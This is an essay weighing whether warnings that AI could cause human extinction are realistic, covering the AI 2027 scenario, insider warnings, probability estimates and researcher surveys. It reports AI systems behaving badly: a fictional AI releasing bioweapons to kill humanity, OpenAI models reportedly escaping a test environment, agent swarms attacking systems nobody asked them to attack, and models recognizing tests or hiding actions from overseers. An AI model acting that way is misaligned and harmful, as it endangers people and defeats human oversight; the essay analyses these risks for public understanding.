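# Are warnings that AI could end humanity realistic? Nature's April 2026 feature and the evidence

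## What Nature reported in April 2026

For decades, a small group of researchers has argued that artificial intelligence could escape human control and destroy humanity. The idea reached a much wider audience in 2023, when many leading technologists used an open letter to ask the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On April 22, 2026, Nature published a feature on the growing number of such warnings by Elizabeth Gibney, a senior physics reporter at the journal, under the headline "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?"

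The headline contains one of the feature's two questions. The other comes from its summary in the contents list of Nature's *Volume 652 Number 8111*: researchers increasingly warn that AI could wipe out humanity, but warnings of doom carry risks of their own. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a well-founded warning can still do damage, for instance by convincing people that nothing will help, and an overblown one can still push a government into a sensible precaution. Nature's editors had already argued in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that doomsday talk fuels competition between nations and lets company executives dominate the debate.

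### The opening scene

Gibney opens with a fictional story in which an AI named Consensus-1 kills humanity. It comes from *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues offered as their best guess at how the next decade of AI might go. Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style, which partly explains why journalists use it.

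In the original, Consensus-1 runs an economy of robots and factories that has outgrown the zones set aside for it and needs the land where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. (Gibney's retelling can leave the impression that this happens in 2035. That is the date of a later and stranger image, in which bioengineered human-like creatures sit in offices on an Earth without people and approve of everything they see.)

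Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as a game, and took comments from more than 100 people. They compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war, and they wrote a second ending in which humans stay in charge. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and their median estimates were somewhat later.

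But each added detail makes a forecast easier to picture and less likely to come true as told, because all the details have to hold at once. The chemical spray shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. If a biologist showed that the spray wouldn't work, that shouldn't lower the estimate much either, since the scenario depicts only one of many possible paths. The scene does give readers specific questions to debate, such as whether an AI could make such weapons, whether anyone would give it the factories, and why it would want the land.

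### Why the fears grew

The people Gibney quotes include Andrea Miotti, who is concerned about machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody controls. According to *Andrea Miotti*, ControlAI's profile of its founder, the non-profit calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, and more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign in the UK parliament. This doesn't make Miotti wrong, but the quotation is a campaigner's argument, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

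Gibney also quotes Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who works on AI governance and has grown "quite nervous". A change of view carries a little more information than a position held all along, because something presumably prompted it. But the phrase comes without a probability and doesn't by itself identify the outcome Hadfield fears.

According to the feature, fear is growing because AI systems can now carry out longer tasks and have access to tools in the real world. Both developments are part of the shift from chatbots to agents. Today's chatbots are based on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot that only produces text can do harm only if a person acts on that text. An AI agent can send a message or run a program itself, because it carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser,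 email or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer).

Researchers commonly measure the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled human, not the AI agent. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the task length at which the best systems succeed half the time at two seconds in 2019 and roughly 17 hours by April 2026, with a doubling every four months. A 50% failure rate is poor for a business that wants dependable work, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about catastrophe, because an agent might get many attempts at something harmful and need only one to succeed, although each failure also gives people a chance to notice.

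Longer tasks and better tools are not enough on their own to produce an AI that people can't stop. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning without human help, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The two developments in Gibney's feature relate to planning and access. Hiding actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown depend on an AI system's goals as well as its abilities. An agent that could work alone for a month but always stopped when its operators told it to would be dangerous mainly if the wrong people controlled it.

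### The terms of the debate

Most of the warnings concern systems more capable than today's, and people use the names for those systems inconsistently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* applies the term to systems that match or surpass humans. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article on the possible causes of human extinction, describes a considerably more capable AGI in the most discussed scenario, with "superhuman cognitive and strategic planning ability". Two people can therefore agree that AGI will arrive by 2030 but mean quite different systems. Superintelligence, such as the fictional Consensus-1, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

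Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because an LLM's behavior comes from training, not from code that developers write line by line. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in *AI 2027* that a company can write a document of goals and rules and train a model on it, but can't check whether the model has internalized them. The review article describes how a highly capable system whose goals differed from ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle to get around. It might also remake the Earth's environment in a way that killed everyone, even if it were indifferent to people rather than hostile.

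Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it. If an agent acts outside human control for an afternoon and an engineer then cuts off its access, that is an accident, perhaps a serious one, but it is not loss of control because people regained control.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which *Extinction of the human species* also gives, instead covers threats to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" prematurely, or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. Intelligent machines might well count as such life. If they do, the last pages of *AI 2027*, where machines flourish across the solar system after humanity has died out, describe a catastrophe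 under Bostrom's definition only if the machines' future is undesirable, whereas under the first definition human extinction is enough.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios cautions that people mean different outcomes by "doom" and that the numbers are gut feelings. According to its article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

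Even estimates of the same outcome may not be comparable, because they can cover different periods. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but gives no date. Fortune (2026) reports that the head of alignment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. The two may disagree by much less than the apparent fivefold gap, since someone who says 10% for the decade could hold a far higher figure for the century.

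### Four claims that people run together

Gibney reports that many researchers worry more about catastrophes short of extinction, such as nuclear war. Under a headline about doom this can sound like a retreat, but it is a different claim. There are at least four in circulation:

- AI causes serious harm. People lose money, health, freedom or their lives because of something an AI system did or helped someone do.
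- AI causes mass death, on the scale of a major war or a severe pandemic.
- Humans permanently lose control, and AI systems decide what happens from then on.
- Everyone dies.

Nuclear war counts as mass death rather than extinction, and AI could contribute to it without having aims of its own. The review article lists three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe. First, people might use AI to wage more powerful offensive warfare, or AI might contribute to a military escalation. Second, AI might speed up sciences such as biology faster than governments can manage the dangers. Third, people might build AGI and lose control of it, which the article links most directly to extinction. A researcher who fears the military route most can think AI extremely dangerous and still doubt that it will cause human extinction.

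Three of the claims nest inside one another. If everyone dies there has been mass death, and mass death is a serious harm, so anyone's probabilities ought to obey

P(everyone dies) ≤ P(mass death) ≤ P(serious harm).

Permanent loss of control doesn't fit on this line, because humans could stay in command of their machines throughout a nuclear war, or lose control and go on living comfortably, as they do for more than two years in *AI 2027* before Consensus-1 turns on them. This makes a bare p(doom) hard to interpret. Someone who says 10% and counts permanent loss of control as doom could consistently put extinction at 9% or at 1%.

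In September 2026, the prominent AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote, in a passage that Axios quotes, that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", and in that case "most people could die". Christiano expects the loss of control but treats the deaths as a possibility, and "most people" is not everyone. Semafor still reported these remarks under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

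Suppose that an AI agent in charge of a hospital's computers deletes patient records to free up storage, and a dozen patients die. That would prove that AI can cause serious harm. Mass death would require the same thing to happen in thousands of hospitals, or the agent to have a weapon. Permanent loss of control would mean that nobody, in the hospital or elsewhere, could ever switch the agent off. Extinction would require a way to kill even people on remote islands and in submarines, which is why Kokotajlo and colleagues had to include drones as well as germs in their scenario. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for its national security work, argues that killing everyone would be very hard.

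The dozen deaths therefore barely change the evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction. Other details of the case might matter more. If the agent had concealed the deletions, or restored its own access after an engineer revoked it, researchers would have learned something about loss of control, even if no patient had been harmed.

The issue of Nature that carried Gibney's feature also ran a news story headlined "Human scientists trounce the best AI agents on complex tasks". By December 2026, AI companies had released considerably stronger models, and Axios had reported real cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Staff at the companies were also issuing public warnings. After one by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, Fortune concluded in September that an AI warning had gone truly mainstream for the first time.

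## Warnings from people who build AI

Jacob Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, Fortune reported, but its message was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety at leading AI companies since 2023, by more senior people. Lichtenberg also notes that repeated exposure can make true and false claims alike seem plausible. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right. It makes more sense to treat the warnings as testimony and ask what each witness could see and stood to gain by speaking.

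### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, to put a number on the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed and offered "somewhere between" 0 and 100%. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he added only that it was "not inconceivable". Two months later he left Google to speak freely about the risks.

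The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the open letter on extinction that same month, on May 30, 2023. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun, both signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign.

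The sentence was short enough for people with very different views to agree on. It gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could sign it as comfortably as someone who put it at 1 in 2. It also didn't commit any company to act. It shows that these executives were willing to call extinction a serious possibility in public, years before the events of 2026, but it is little evidence of how likely they thought extinction was.

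Some later warnings came from people leaving AI companies. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, also left amid disputes over safety. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

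### September 2026

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On September 8 he announced he was leaving the industry. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as writing that the companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

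Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate against competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers can see the danger and still carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was making a real effort but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks leads the company's work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He added that extinction or something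 similarly bad could come in the next few years and that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* includes all three statements.

The next day Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit. Semafor describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His main reasons were that AI might soon automate AI research, which could set off a very rapid acceleration, and that companies train their agents to maximize reward, which might lead an agent to undermine human control and hide what it had done.

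Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. If people get through the first year, the chance of trouble in the following two is

1 − 0.85/0.96 ≈ 11.5%,

or about 6% a year. He described the numbers as a way of stating subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and on its Safety and Security Committee, according to the Foundation's announcement. He also observes the company's own board, without a vote. The committee seat may matter more than the lack of a vote, because the committee has the authority to halt a model's release, according to a passage that a commenter under Christiano's statement quotes from a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. News reports described his role differently.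 Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, while Semafor wrote of a "nonprofit safety team".

Hinton partly backed Hubinger's figure in the same week. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reports that he told the BBC there was a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years, but the words it quotes are milder. Hinton said a 10% chance "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

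Amodei's warning came next, on September 12 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He says he became convinced because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

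His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

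Pacing here means slowing down rather than halting. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

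### What an insider is placed to know

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the AI companies, asks which claims Coxon was qualified to make. He defends Coxon against people who had dismissed him as an entry-level employee. After about three years at the two companies, Coxon could presumably testify to what people there commonly think, and Hubinger then corroborated his account. Marcus sees less reason to trust AI researchers on how the world works outside their technical field. He argues that anyone who predicts machines will wipe out humanity is imagining a war, and that these people seem to know nothing about how wars work.

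That division seems right, and it doesn't undermine Coxon's central claim, which was about what his colleagues believe. People who aren't worried have little reason to resign and speak out, so those who do are not a fair sample of people who work in AI. Surveys are a better guide to how many people in the field share that belief.

The link Marks describes between seniority and worry could have two explanations. Senior staff might worry more because they see more, including the newest models and the results of internal tests. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and many who joined them early had worried about AI for years, so senior staff would tend to be more worried even if they had seen nothing alarming. Evidence that people grow more worried after they gain access would help to show which explanation is right. Christiano did change his mind, but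 the incidents he cites were public, so his case isn't evidence of that kind.

Insiders see models before anyone else does. Axios argues that this makes it reckless not to take them seriously, but concedes that the warnings are "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise". So far, insiders have offered few details that outsiders lack. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident, which had already been in the news. He was more useful on a smaller point in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), where he described models recognizing that they are being tested as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He had seen this himself, and outside researchers can check it.

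The most valuable testimony is probably Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. As head of alignment science, he would surely know of a plan if there were one, and the admission embarrasses his employer. It doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and somebody may work out a plan before it does. It isn't an accusation of misconduct either. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

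Insiders may also hold things back. In the comments under his statement, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which included a promise not to disparage the company. Other commenters assumed that he had softened his wording because he was about to become a director.

### The numbers

The probabilities drew most of the attention, although working at an AI company helps people least in estimating those. Axios collected several of the estimates below, and Fortune reports the condition Hinton attached to his.

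| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", with no period reported |
| Elon Musk, co-founder of OpenAI | About 20% | "Doom", with no period reported |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wiping out humans after superintelligence arrives |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
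| Paul Christiano | 4% and 15% | Loss of control within one year and within three |
| Yann LeCun | None | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

These estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hinton's estimate also depends on superintelligence arriving. Someone who accepts it but sees only a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade should put the risk from superintelligence in that decade at no more than 5–10%.

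Even a table of matching estimates would have a deeper problem, because nobody can practice predicting human extinction. Weather forecasters become reliable by issuing thousands of forecasts and finding out the next day how they did. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extinction in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Extinction would be the more informative result, but no one would survive to learn from it. If everyone is still here in ten years, that result favors the second researcher by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, because the first had given survival a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99.

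According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". He and LeCun won the same award for closely related work, yet LeCun considers the danger remote, so people who know how neural networks learn can evidently still disagree about the risk.

Hubinger's 10% is a gut feeling and should be read only as a sign that he regards extinction as a real possibility within his lifetime. This imprecision isn't reassuring, because we can't know that the risk is small if nobody knows how to estimate it.

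### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The timing made this charge easy to make. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, for either a blunder or "fear marketing". The shares began trading on November 19, a little over ten weeks after Coxon's resignation. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

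The first reply is that the same people had been giving the same warnings for years. Hinton called extinction "not inconceivable" in March 2023, and Amodei signed the one-sentence letter two months later. This is good evidence that the warnings weren't invented for the share sale, but it is weaker evidence against a broader financial motive, because AI companies were also raising money in 2023.

Some of the people who gave warnings also quit their jobs. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had, in his words, nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI of the same recklessness, so it is unlikely that he was trying to promote the company. Christiano says that he has no OpenAI equity. These points don't rule out a financial motive for everyone. Hubinger and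 Marks stayed in their jobs, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

The third reply, that a business looking for hype would hardly invite regulation, is the weakest, because critics already say that regulation is part of what the companies want. Whether regulation would favor them depends largely on the kind of rule. A costly license would burden a startup more than a large company, while a limit on the pace of the most advanced models would bind the companies in the lead. Amodei asks for a limit on pace, and he had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Yet the pacing essay also promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the proposal might not hurt Anthropic's business much if its rivals had to slow down as well.

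Another argument against the companies' sincerity is that people who really expected a 10% chance of extinction would stop work. Stanciuc's account of Coxon's argument suggests why many don't: each of them believes that stopping would hand the lead to somebody less careful. That belief can be sincere, but it is also very convenient for anyone with a well-paid job in AI. Coxon told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton is glad Anthropic talks about the dangers but doubts that the fear of China getting there first is the right reason to carry on.

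Marcus makes the most defensible version of the charge, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. He accepts that at least some companies believe their own warnings. But he thinks the net effect of a decade of doom talk has been to make the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that a technology could end the world conclude that it must be worth owning. The record share sale fits that explanation, but it fits others equally well, including one from an investor Kennedy interviewed, who thought that people were nervous about AI and bought the shares as a last chance to make money before things got worse. The sale shows that investors weren't frightened off, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

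Deliberate marketing is a poor explanation in Coxon's case, at least. A company could also profit from an accurate warning, so even when a warning is marketing, that doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

### Does working in AI make someone a worse judge of it?

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith but thinks people should discount what they say. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Hubinger's figure seems to him to have no basis. He adds that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that Hassabis's forecast of an end to all disease in a decade or so similarly dismays people who develop drugs.

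Some predictions by people who build AI have been embarrassingly wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Such mistakes can happen because people whose colleagues all expect a revolution hear few objections and may take their colleagues' confidence for independent evidence. Public agreement among three Anthropic researchers therefore doesn't amount to three independent confirmations of a 10% risk.

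But some of the record counts against Ball's view. Amodei points out that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. Anyone who had dismissed the industry's enthusiasts back then as exaggerating would have been badly surprised.

Ball's objection applies to forecasts, but some of the most important testimony isn't a forecast. A mechanic who says that the brakes are missing may be bad at estimating the chance of a crash, but that is no reason to doubt him about the brakes. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence describes the current state of his own department's work. Unreliable forecasters can also be wrong in either direction. Ball's own example of Hassabis shows that people in AI can expect too much good from it, and someone with that bias would underestimate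 the risk.

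## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach the AI researchers who don't issue public warnings, but the results of the two most quoted surveys seem to conflict. Skeptics cite one to show that only 3% of researchers worry about extinction, while people who are worried cite the other to show that researchers see a 5% chance of it.

Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked how likely a catastrophe was and reported the median, or middle, answer.

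UCL's figure is the share of researchers who worry most about extinction, while AI Impacts' is the median probability they give it, and neither can be inferred from the other. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, perhaps because they see it every day, UCL would report 0% and AI Impacts would report a median of 5%. If instead 97 of them thought extinction was impossible, and the other three put it at 50% and worried about it most, UCL would report 3% and AI Impacts would report a median of 0%.

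### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe the UCL survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI papers posted online since 2020, and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate in the paper counts everyone who started the survey. The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 answers.

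The paper is from March 2026, but the researchers answered the survey between June 20 and July 22, 2024, two years before the incidents and resignations of summer 2026. The 3% is therefore not a measure of current opinion.

The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control made up 4.0%, and existential risk 3.4%, or about 126 people.

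The 3.4% looks larger next to the other results, because even the most common worry accounted for barely a tenth of the answers. Environmental harm accounted for 1.3%, which does not mean that the other 98.7% think AI is harmless to the environment.

The number also depends on how the team defined its categories. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) cover related fears. Together with existential risk and alignment, they total 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because the team could put one answer in up to three categories, and some people who mentioned alignment surely had smaller problems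 in mind than the end of humanity. The share whose top worry was extinction or losing control of AI is therefore between 3% and 10%.

The categories also group worries by cause rather than severity. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague would probably fall under malicious use, along with one who feared more convincing phishing emails.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks. This is fair as a description of what concerns researchers. Extinction is far more prominent in the public debate than among their worries, and only 9% of them thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But the team didn't ask how likely extinction was, so the survey can't show that researchers dismiss it.

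Doubt about AGI may be one reason so few respondents worried most about existential risk. About half (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, though the survey didn't define AGI. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who don't expect very powerful AI have little reason to fear it, and those who disagreed were much more likely to complain about hype (10% compared with 2%). But even among those who agreed, about 95% named a different main worry.

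### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of an October 2023 AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper in October 2025, two years after the survey.

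Each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the cause in the first question was future advances in AI. The second question had a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first but with "within the next 100 years" added.

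Nearly all respondents also estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. For that question, they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
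| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines outdo workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The 5% usually reported as the chance of extinction is the median answer to a question that also covered permanent disempowerment, so the median for extinction alone is at most 5%. AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

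Researchers' answers varied widely around the 5% median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Many researchers see almost no risk and many see an enormous one, so the median alone might give the mistaken impression of a field that is mildly concerned.

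There is also something wrong with the 10% in the second row. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so

P(catastrophe from inability to control AI) ≤ P(catastrophe from AI).

Yet the group that got the narrower question gave the higher median. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and should have given coherent answers on average. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The effect is smaller than the medians suggest, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share who said 10% or more was 51% in the group with the narrower question and 47% in the other, which was enough to make the medians 10% and 5%.

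Wording had a much larger effect on another question. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave 2116. It is hard to see how machines could do all tasks 69 years before they could do all occupations.

The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. But the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers who came to expect powerful AI sooner evidently didn't become more pessimistic about its effects, at least not in that year.

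### If they mean 5%, why aren't they more worried?

AI Impacts also asked about worries, and its results were similar to UCL's where the two surveys overlap. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next (79%), followed by dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control people (73% each). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals wasn't in the top five, although more than 30% said each of the eleven scenarios deserved at least substantial concern.

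This makes the 5% harder to take literally. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as killing 400 million people for certain. If researchers believed the risk was anywhere near that large, we might expect most of them to rank it above fake videos as a concern.

One explanation is that people worry about things that are close, likely and partly within their power, rather than in proportion to expected deaths. A smoker can accept that cigarettes may well kill him and still say he worries most about the rent. The other explanation is that many respondents hadn't thought about the question before and wrote 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

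Some evidence supports the second explanation. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it little or very little, meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so more thought doesn't seem to make the concern go away. But because people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, the figure probably doesn't reflect much expertise.

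### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them are asked "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents have to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers believe.

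He has a point about the assumption. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's own association in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But only the last of the four questions in the table above requires the assumption, and the median was no lower on the other three. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, which is harder to answer because nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, also objects that the questions don't specify how AI would kill everyone.

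Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Grace has also written at length about the counterarguments to AI causing extinction. The funders may still have influenced which questions the group thought worth asking, but the wording of the questions matters more, and anyone can check it.

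Another concern is that the results would be too high if people who fear AI were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% had a particular interest in the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. The median was also 5% among people who had barely thought about the subject, so activists can't have produced that result.

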